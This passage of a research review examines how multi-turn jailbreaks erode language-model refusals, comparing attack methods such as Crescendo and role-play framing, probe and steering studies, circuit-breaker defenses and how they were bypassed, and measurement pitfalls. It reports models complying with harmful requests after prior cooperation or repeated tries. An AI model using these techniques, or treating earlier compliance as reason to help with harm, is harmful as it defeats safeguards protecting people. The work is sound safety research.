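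Two copies of the same pretrained model failed on nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same text, and to 0.779 when the text also differed. All of these models had the same refusal examples, so those examples can't explain why the models failed on different requests. The recognition view can explain it if refusal training attaches to whatever representations a particular run produced. But the wording view could explain it in the same way, through differences in how models from each run represent words. The result is also a reason for caution about the other studies here, most of which examined only one trained version of each model.

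### Whether the probes are reading harm

A probe can score well without detecting harm. Maruyama and Pace found that their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 in Olmo 3 near random initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and even an untrained network represents different words differently, so a direction can separate the prompts by vocabulary.

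Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Another test used pairs in which the harmless prompt was a cleaned-up version of the harmful one, with the same sentence structure. On those pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and the scores rose as pretraining went on. This supports the view that the model learns a real concept of harm in pretraining, but it also means that a high AUROC on ordinary test prompts is weak evidence of that concept.

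*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives a stronger reply to this objection. It used a version of XSTest in which harmful and harmless prompts are worded similarly, so a probe given only surface features scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. A probe on the internal states of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which doesn't use attention, scored 0.99.

Comparing languages offers another check, because a translated request shares few words with the original. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model that refused unevenly across English and several Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the harm directions for different languages were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.95. The change that accompanied refusal came in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to those directions. A model can apparently detect harm about equally well in two languages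 and still refuse much more often in one of them, although the harm signal in this model was somewhat stronger in English.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Even if a probe does detect harm, the model may not use that information to generate its reply. The usual test is to change the signal and see whether behavior changes, but almost any large change to the hidden states affects behavior somehow. Kwon's control experiments show how much this matters.

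Kwon made a small Qwen model begin its replies compliantly, which stopped nearly all refusals. Adding the harm direction to the hidden states during the reply restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests in one setting and 33% in another. Random directions of the same size restored it for 14% and 16% on average, and for 60% in the most extreme case, so about a third to a half of the effect was not specific to harm. Kwon also tried replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests. This restored refusal every time, but so did the control, which used the average for harmless requests.

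The probe was also less reliable when harmful requests were phrased in unfamiliar ways. It gave harmful requests from AdvBench, whose style it had been trained on, an average score of 0.97 out of 1, but those with different phrasing averaged 0.49.

Kwon also withdrew a conclusion close to the recognition view. In an early analysis, Kwon found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. But the cosine was low largely because the model had refused harmless requests that contained alarming words, and the conclusion failed when Kwon varied harm and wording independently. Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine of about 0.1, for Llama 2, but they measured their two directions at different tokens, which could itself lower the cosine. A low cosine is therefore much weaker evidence of separation than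 the inversion test.

Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly how models use moral information, by swapping parts of the hidden state between matched harmful and harmless requests and comparing each part's effect with that of a full swap. In Olmo 3, swapping progressively larger parts of the moral representation produced up to 66% of the full effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about 24%, no more than a single harm direction produced. The model therefore used the representation to judge right and wrong, but used only a small part of it for refusal. Llama-3.1-8B used it about as much for refusal as for judgment. The Olmo result rests on 42 pairs of requests, and Olmo 3 rarely refused the kind of harmful request in this experiment, so the link between its moral representation and refusal may be unusually weak.

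Some attacks seem to work by weakening the model's recognition of harm. Weng and colleagues measured a harm signal and a refusal signal in models under several automated attacks. The most successful attack, which wraps the request in a different task, produced the weakest harm signal in all three models they plotted. Two others left more of the harm signal in place, but the refusal signal was still weak. Weng and colleagues also used the signals to decide which requests needed a reminder about safety or helpfulness. The average error was 38% with the harm signal alone, 35% with the refusal signal alone and 30% with both, which suggests that the two don't always rise and fall together.

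Nearly all of this evidence comes from single messages. The models tested are open, and most are small, because outside researchers can't read the hidden states of closed ones. The evidence covers reworded requests fairly well, but it is thinner for requests split across several messages, where each message may be harmless and there is nothing yet to recognize. It is also thinner for conversations that drift gradually toward harm, where the model's internal signal of harm might fade from turn to turn.

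The recognition view fits the effect of persistence better than the wording view does, since a model could represent a repeated request as harmful every time and still comply. But it doesn't explain why the model complies with the fifth request after refusing the first four. If the request is the same and the model still represents it as harmful, something in the turns between must have weakened the link between that representation and refusal.

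## The view that the conversation itself weakens refusal

On this view, a model's response to a message depends on the turns before it, and most of all on the model's own replies. After enough cooperative answers, the model will comply with a request it would have refused at the start of the chat, even if it represents the harm correctly the whole time.

Salmani and Lewis suggested that this might explain the decline in their long conversations. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that models are more likely to comply with a harmful request when it follows hundreds of examples of compliance.

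Researchers can also test this view by keeping the last message word for word and changing only the conversation before it. If the view is right, the refusal rate should change. On the simplest version of the wording view, the rate should hardly change, because the last message still contains the same cues.

### Changing the history under a fixed question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2024 human red-teaming, ran this test in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They kept the final query of conversations aimed at harmful content and changed what came before it. In some runs they shuffled the earlier parts, averaging over three random orders. In others they cut each part to 30% or 50% of its length, or kept only the last one or two parts.

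Shuffling the parts of the conversation reduced compliance substantially, even though all the content remained. Truncating the conversation also reduced compliance. Keeping the last two parts produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which is unexpected if cooperation simply accumulates. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes noise once the opening is removed.

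Confusion could explain some of this. The last question in a conversation often depends on what came earlier, so a model that sees the earlier parts in the wrong order, or only half of each, may not understand what the user wants. Its reply would then contain less harmful content, and a judge would record less compliance, even if the model were no more inclined to refuse.

Inserting a refusal avoids most of this problem because the rest of the conversation stays in place. Li and colleagues added a short refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. Compliance fell each time, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening part. They don't describe a control that used a neutral sentence in the same position, so a little of the effect may come from the interruption.

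They also removed the history altogether, so that Llama-3-8B received each message as if it were the first. The attack then succeeded on 68.5% of the goals, down from 94% with the full method. History therefore contributed, but rewording and repeated attempts must have been the main reasons the attack still succeeded without it.

Their measurements inside Llama-3-8B point the same way. They tracked how far the final layer's hidden state extended along the refusal direction.

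| Point in the conversation | Projection on the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.008 |

Li and colleagues attribute the steady fall to the model's own compliant replies, but about 94% of it happens at the first turn, when there is hardly any history. The main difference between the first two rows is how the user asked. The later decline is consistent with the conversation view, but it is tiny, and a projection of 0.13 is already close to zero. The refusal direction also tracks whether the model will refuse more than whether it judges the request harmful, so we can't tell from the numbers whether the model stopped recognizing the harm.

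### Earlier answers and earlier refusals

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how a model's own earlier cooperation affects refusal. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, they asked three reasoning models for help making regulated substances, in 126,000 conversations. They tested seven principles of influence from social psychology, including commitment, the tendency of people to act consistently with what they have already done. When the conversation history showed the model answering an easier request of the same kind, compliance with the main request rose from 47% to 83%.

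That is a large effect for one earlier turn, and one of the two largest in the study. All seven principles together raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the results depended heavily on how each one was worded.

Jordan provides some evidence on whether any friendly exchange would have had the same effect, from nine commercial models that include the three Meincke and colleagues used. Within each comparison, the final request was identical. It asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which of them most deserves some criticism, and the models often declined. Jordan wrote 60 such questions and ran each ten times per model in several settings. In one, the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same institutions. In another, it first received a much more extreme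 version of the request, which it nearly always declined. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models agreed.

| Model | Asked alone | After answering a harmless question | After the more extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
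| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Answering a harmless question first made all nine models less compliant, by about 18 points on average. Meincke and colleagues tested three of these models (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and found that first answering an easier version of an objectionable request raised compliance by 36 points. Answering a harmless question first lowered compliance on the same three models by between 10 and 35 points. So it seems to matter what the model has already agreed to do, and one helpful turn isn't enough to raise compliance. The comparison is loose because one study asked for opinions and the other for instructions, and neither tested both kinds of history with the same request.

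Earlier refusals had no consistent effect. After the more extreme request, four Claude models became more willing to answer the milder one, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less willing. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be noise. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied about equally often when asked directly, so their baseline compliance rates can't explain why they changed in opposite directions.

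Jordan also tried an unrelated refusal, where the model declined an extreme request on a different topic. This raised compliance by 17 points on Opus 5 and 11 points on Opus 4.5, but lowered it significantly on five other models, by 12 to 31 points. On every model, compliance was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one. Asking for less after a refusal therefore helps the user somewhat on every model, but on many models the refusal itself lowers compliance by more than asking for less raises it.

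Jordan's explanation is that a model continues the policy it has just stated. A model that has declined to rank institutions because no objective ranking exists can still offer one tentative opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to write harmful instructions also covers a request for shorter ones. This fits the results when Jordan repeated the experiment with requests from public test sets that a model had sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance, which had risen 36.5 points on the opinion questions, fell 13.3 points.

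That second set is closer to the requests refusal training is meant to stop, and Jordan's results on it broadly agree with what Li and colleagues found when they inserted refusals. An earlier refusal in the conversation mostly protects against later compliance, or at least doesn't make it more likely. But Jordan left openly harmful requests out of this experiment, so the agreement covers only borderline material.

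The type of content requested affected the models' responses more than anything in the conversation history. Jordan took 265 of the sometimes-refused requests for usable content and replaced each with a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of these on all four attempts, with no earlier turns. An explanation is often less harmful than instructions, so most of those answers were probably fine. But a conversation that shifts from instructions to explanations will get more answers for this reason alone, and someone who looks only at the number of turns could easily attribute the increase to the conversation itself.

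### The same content in one turn or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of multiple turns more directly. They sent each prompt to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, once as a single message and once divided over several turns, and labeled the replies by hand. The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%.

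The averages are close, but the two formats often succeeded on different prompts. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message, and none worked only as a conversation. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to one format doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

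Luck could produce much of this mismatch, because each prompt ran only once per format. Suppose every prompt had an even chance of working in each format. A quarter would work both times, half would work once and a quarter would never work. Two-thirds of the successful prompts would then work in only one format, which is more than the half seen on Claude 3 Opus. Luck could also explain the lopsided split on that model. The percentages fit a count of only 12 successful prompts, of which five worked only as a conversation and one only as a single message. Six coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

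The prompts were also encoded, because plain versions had hardly ever worked in early trials. A model had to decode the request before it could answer or refuse, and some of the older models couldn't. GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the single messages and 17% of the conversations, compared with 94% and 87% for Claude 3 Opus. Among prompts that the model understood, single messages succeeded 28.7% of the time and conversations 36.1%. The overall averages may therefore somewhat understate the advantage of the divided format, because they include prompts the models didn't understand.

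Even so, this tests splitting more than it tests the conversation view. The early turns contained pieces of the code and no harmful request, so the model hadn't conceded anything before the last message. Its own cooperative replies, which are supposed to weaken refusal the most, were missing.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed human red-teamers' recorded conversations into single messages. They found that these messages could work as well as the original conversations, although their headline figures use the best of three versions.

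### How budgets and judges change the ranking

Most studies compare complete attack methods without holding the content fixed, and a method that uses long conversations usually also gets more attempts. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues checked how much this matters by running five published multi-turn methods on the same 159 goals.

The generous budget followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and the attacker couldn't start over. Zhang and colleagues first counted successes using each method's usual judge, then counted only those on which three different judges agreed. These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o.

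| Method | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

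Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the five, rises from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes when the budget shrinks. Foot-in-the-Door hardly depends on the budget, but the three judges agree on only about a fifth of its successes. The order varies by model. On GPT-5, X-Teaming comes first under the strictest conditions with 25.2%, and Chain of Attack falls from 81.1% to 11.3%.

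Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, so the last column doesn't necessarily show the true rates. Some of the rejected replies may have been harmful. The ranking changes because the judges reject far more successes from some methods than from others.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge can create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

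$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time both as a single message and as a conversation. On single messages, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On conversations it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both formats, but it has made the conversations look 14 points more dangerous. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy doesn't rule this out.

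Zhang and colleagues held budgets and judges constant, then swapped parts between the methods to see which parts mattered. Most of the remaining difference came from how a method writes its messages. The two strongest methods write each message after seeing the model's previous reply, which may help them choose a better next question. If so, the conversation gives an attacker useful information, whether or not it changes how the model treats a given message. But all five methods used several turns, so the comparison can't measure how much the turns themselves add.

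### Twenty tries at 57%

Repeated attempts raise a success rate even if the model never changes. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If a try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison sampled 392 replies per request for one method and only one for its rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

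Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that repetition alone can produce a high success rate. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model with about as many tries, though with a slightly different judge. Both figures are probably too high as measures of danger because, as they point out, many of the requests weren't really harmful.

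Chance alone could explain some cases in which persistence works. A model with a 20% chance of answering a request on each try has a 67% chance of answering at least once in five tries. It could refuse four times and comply on the fifth without the conversation having weakened the link between harm and refusal.

The formula also applies to the past-tense questions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion put to GPT-4o. If every request had matched the first-try average of 57%, the success rate after 20 tries would have been

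$$1-(1-0.57)^{20} \approx 0.99999995$$

The observed rate was 88%, and the rates in this study often began to level off after about ten tries. The most likely reason is that the requests had very different chances of success. For example, suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 succeeded 86% of the time, 28 succeeded 20% of the time and 12 never succeeded.

| Tries | Every request at 57% | Requests with different chances |
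|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 82% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 100% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% |

Many other mixtures would fit about as well, so these particular numbers are only an illustration. The direction is certain, however. For a given average chance $\bar p$, requests with unequal chances $p_i$ always do worse over repeated tries than requests that are all alike:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

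Extra tries don't help with requests that would succeed anyway, and they help little with those that almost never succeed. Even the latter may succeed occasionally, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 100% on a different set of 50 requests by allowing 100 tries.

Two methods with the same average success rate on one try can therefore have very different success rates after 20. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate over 49 tries rose with randomness because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

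Differences in difficulty between requests can also look like an effect of conversation history. In the mixed example, 57% of first tries succeed but only 27% of second tries do, because the requests that fail the first time are mostly the difficult ones. The first refusal has no effect in this example, but someone comparing the two rates might conclude that it made the model more careful. Jordan cites a 2025 study of red-teaming in several languages in which attack success was 54.7% overall but 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of the requests. Experiments that insert a refusal into an otherwise identical history are therefore more convincing than records of conversations where one happened to occur.

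### Which claims about history survive

The evidence supports the basic claim that the same final message can get a different response after a different history. Compliance rates can differ by tens of percentage points. Jordan's experiment, which used recent commercial models, is the cleanest demonstration. It used the same questions and the same number of runs in every setting and measured compliance only at the final reply, so neither extra attempts nor a difference in difficulty can explain its results.

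The general claim that models refuse less as turns accumulate is much weaker. A short conversation doesn't by itself make a model more compliant. One harmless exchange made all nine models tested more reluctant, at least for mild opinion questions, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues, two parts of a conversation produced less compliance than one. Length may still matter over dozens of turns, which neither study tested.

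Meincke and colleagues provide good support for the narrower claim that a model is more likely to cooperate with an objectionable request after cooperating with an earlier one. This effect would also explain a decline like the one in Salmani and Lewis's conversations, where the simulated user kept returning to the same harmful aim. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues doesn't show why the earlier answer has this effect. The model may follow it as a precedent, or the answer may simply make the subject look acceptable. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could keep the user's messages the same and replace only the model's replies, for instance with equally informative text that the user supplies.

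An oblique path can succeed without a long conversation. In one experiment, attacks achieved nearly 70% of their goals without any conversation history, and condensed conversations worked about as well as full ones. The success rate of a multi-turn attack therefore can't be attributed to the multiple turns unless it is compared with a single-message attack that had as many tries and the same judge. The 2024 red-teaming results and most published comparisons don't meet that condition.

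## Does the model register the harm as the topic drifts?

By the last turn of a gradually drifting conversation, the model is answering a mild-looking question with harmful content. The recognition view implies that the model still represents that content as harmful, and two studies of hidden states seem to disagree about whether it does. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that a harmful reply scored as more harmless on probes as the preceding conversation grew longer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones in later turns.

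### A defense aimed at the reply

The earlier study began with a defense from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The defense changes the hidden states that a model passes through while it writes a harmful answer, so in principle it should work however the user asks. RR, one of the four defenses that human red-teamers attacked in 2024, uses this method.

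Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies, some with the request removed so that the model's existing refusals don't get in the way. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless lookalikes from XSTest and, for Llama 3, some refusals. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert$$

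Here $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the hidden states of the original model and the one in training, $x_s$ is text from the circuit breaker set, $x_r$ is text from the retain set, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term reaches zero when the new hidden states for harmful text are at right angles to the old ones, and training pushes them no further because ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second term keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were. Its weight starts at zero and equals the first term's by the last step.

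On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. The average covers plain direct requests and nine kinds of single-turn attack that the training hadn't included. Without the direct requests, the rate with circuit breakers is 4.1%. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Even there, it may be too strong for attackers with full access to the model, because *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate with a modified attack that uses such access.

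Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo against the same hardened model, with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. Each attempt could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. Its success rate was 54.2%, compared with 64.2% against the original model. The human red-teamers had done about equally well against this defense.

Comparing 54.2% with 3.8% exaggerates the contrast because the tests used different goals, judges and numbers of retries. Comparing how much the hardening helped in each test is fairer. It eliminated about nine-tenths of the successful attacks in the single-turn tests and about one-sixth of Crescendo's.

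Circuit breakers respond to the hidden states of a harmful reply, but the hardened model wrote harmful replies without triggering them. We can infer, without training a probe, that its hidden states during those replies differed from the ones in training. The model may have stopped representing the content as harmful, or the long conversation may have changed its hidden states in other ways.

### One reply with more and more history

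Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on 2,400 prompt-reply pairs from each of the two circuit breaker datasets. Each token of a reply was a separate example, labeled harmful or harmless according to the dataset it came from. The probes classified held-out tokens with an accuracy of 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the hardened one. But the test was easy because the tokens were split randomly between training and test data, so tokens from the same reply could end up in both.

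The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the wording of the final harmful reply fixed. They fed it to the model first with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. At each length, they measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe labeled harmful. The share tended to fall as they added turns, usually with a sharp drop when they added the first piece of earlier history, though one of the five conversations didn't show that drop. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the share rose considerably.

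Since the reply never changed, its wording can't explain the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message is openly harmful, so the model's hidden states stay in a "benign" region from one turn to the next, and the model complies.

Two further tests examined the role of the model's own earlier replies. The first merged the whole history into a single user message, so that nothing marked those replies as the model's own. The probe readings hardly changed, and four of the five merged messages still elicited the harmful content. The second test kept the history in place but prevented the model from drawing on its earlier replies when it wrote the final one. The share of harmful tokens rose in some conversations and barely changed in others.

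The merging test is some evidence against one version of the conversation view. If a model complied because it recognized earlier concessions as its own, removing the markers should have changed the result. The content of those replies may still matter, as the masking test suggests for some conversations. But five conversations, all successful attacks made by hand with one method, can't show how common either pattern is.

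### Harm that becomes easier to separate

Husieva and Alvarez ran a broader test, using three models from different developers and three automated attacks. The attacks were Crescendo; ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful subject through characters connected with it; and X-Teaming, which plans a strategy before it starts. They ran each attack 20 times per goal, with at most ten turns per attempt.

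They presented each conversation to the model in four ways:

- **Full context:** the conversation as it happened.
- **No context:** only the latest user message.
- **Neutral context:** the harmful goal itself, after a run of harmless filler turns.
- **Compressed context:** the whole conversation merged into one user message.

The neutral condition, a control that Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't have, separates the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content.

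Several harmfulness directions were computed, each as the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless inputs at the end of the user's message. One came from single messages, one from the same messages after filler turns, and one from the final turns of real attacks and harmless conversations. The computation used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals, matched by topic, and the test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another dataset.

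AUROC rose from early turns to late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and was highest on full conversations. Removing the history generally lowered it, so the signal depended on more than the latest message. The direction taken from real attacks did best overall, while the two based on the bare goals were less consistent across layers. The harmfulness direction from one attack worked moderately well on the others, although the directions had low to moderate cosine similarity to each other.

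Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They also find that harmfulness aligns only weakly with a direction related to refusal, as the recognition view would predict.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, original and hardened | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Attacks | Crescendo | Crescendo, ActorAttack, X-Teaming |
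| Tokens measured | The final reply | The end of the user's message |
| Training text | Single messages with replies | Single messages and conversations |
| Measure | Share of tokens labeled harmful | AUROC between harmful and harmless conversations |
| With more turns | The reply looks more harmless | Harm is easier to separate |
| History merged into one message | Almost no change | Separation generally falls |

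The last row may be only weak evidence of a second disagreement. A direction computed from the final turns of full conversations could fit merged text less well even if the model represents the harm just as clearly.

### The user's message and the model's reply

The two studies measured different tokens, so both could be right. A model might represent the harm when it finishes reading the user's message but no longer represent it by the time it writes the answer. Zhao and colleagues found such a split for direct requests.

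Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found a similar split when a single message wraps a harmful request in a role-play. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, form and requested output, and subtracted the average hidden states of the two groups. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be this difference for plain requests and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the difference when the same requests are inside a role-play. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the share of the original difference that survives is

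$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a toy model represents each token with two numbers, and $\mathbf{r}$ is (2, 0) both at the request and at the start of the reply. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is (1.8, 0.6) at the request and (0.4, 1) at the start of the reply, $\rho$ falls from 0.9 to 0.2. In real models, the difference stayed strong at the request whenever the role-play overturned a refusal, but shrank at the tokens that open the reply. Reversing selected changes in the hidden states at those opening tokens restored refusal, so this part of the evidence is causal.

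Token position is unlikely to explain everything, however. Harm is normally easy to detect in the tokens of a harmful reply. Zou and colleagues stopped the original Llama model whenever a probe flagged any token of its reply, which cut the average success rate over direct requests and four single-turn attacks from 32.6% to 6.8%. The model had also failed to refuse in those attacks, but the probe still caught most of the harmful replies. Something about a drifting conversation must therefore change either the reply's hidden states or how well a probe can detect harm in them.

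### Probes trained on single messages

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single messages and their replies, so long conversations were a distribution shift for the probes too. If the probes' scores fell for that reason, the model could still be representing the harm as clearly as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the probes measured the model's representation of harm rather than some other difference between the conversations and the training data.

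A probe can miss a harmful request even when the model's hidden states contain the information needed to detect it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One kind of probe, trained mostly on short inputs, missed 87.9% of harmful requests placed in very long inputs. After training on long inputs as well, it missed 1.3%. Gemini itself hadn't changed, so its hidden states had contained the necessary information before the probe was retrained.

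The same probe had more trouble with conversations than with length alone. It missed 35.9% of multi-turn attacks, and 29.3% after the extra training, even though the training data for both versions included multi-turn attacks.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel, though for a different concept: whether a model represents that it lacks the information to answer a question. The researchers trained probes on single questions and applied them to conversations in which the user supplied the facts one turn at a time. In the middle and late layers, where the probes worked best on single questions, their AUROC on the conversations was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of four models. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the turns backward. New probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, and the direction they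 used was 57 to 81 degrees from anything in the single-question data. For one model, leaving out its own earlier replies raised the old probe's best score from 0.79 to 0.83, so the replies were part of the cause.

If harm behaves the same way, a probe trained on single messages could classify a falling share of tokens as harmful even if the model's recognition of harm never weakened. In the merging test, a single user message also gave low readings, so the turn markers can't be responsible, but the length or subject matter of the added text could be. An unrelated harmless history of the same length would have been a useful control.

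Retraining a probe on conversations doesn't show what it measures, either. When Kamiński and colleagues compared turns at the same position in a conversation, a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did as well as the retrained probes.

The same doubt applies to harm probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from its training sources but recognized only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. When GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, probes on this model still labeled 75% to 91% of the harmless versions as harmful, depending on the datasets. An accuracy of 0.997 on text from familiar sources is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a concept of harm.

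### Separation and strength

The two studies also used different measures, and one can change without the other. AUROC depends only on whether harmful examples score higher than harmless ones, while the share of tokens labeled harmful depends on a fixed boundary, which Bullwinkel and colleagues set using single messages.

Suppose a probe gives direct harmful requests a score of about 8 and classifies anything above 5 as harmful. Early in a set of drifting conversations, three harmful ones score 2, 3 and 4, and three harmless ones score 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Later, the harmful ones score 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and the harmless ones score 1, 1.5 and 2. The AUROC rises from 0.67 to a perfect 1, but the probe classifies every conversation as harmless at both points.

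A model could register the harm and still not refuse. If refusal requires a signal as strong as the one a direct request produces, a weaker signal won't trigger it, even if it cleanly separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. Li and colleagues tracked the refusal direction from turn to turn and found that refusal-related signals, at least, can weaken this much.

Husieva and Alvarez can't tell whether the models used the signal they found, because they measured hidden states without changing them. Their "refusal-related" direction is also only a proxy for refusal. They computed it by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, based on a judge's score for the final reply, but an attack can also fail because the model answers vaguely or misunderstands the question.

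The comparison may also make a weak alignment more likely. The successful and failed attacks all pursued harmful goals, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of the harm they share. The difference could be nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction even if the model's refusals depend heavily on harm. The weak alignment is therefore consistent with the recognition view but adds little support for it.

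Even a signal that detects harm perfectly may be hard to turn into a refusal. In a small Qwen model, Kwon found a harm direction that separated harmful from harmless requests without error. Adding it at every token, at the best setting, brought refusals of harmful requests back to 83%, but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests.

### Early turns with little to detect

The model may be working correctly even when AUROC is low in the first few turns. Crescendo starts with an innocent question, and a model that represents it as innocent is right. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that harm becomes easier to separate because later messages are more openly harmful. AUROC may then rise because the attack becomes more explicit, with no change in how well the model recognizes harm.

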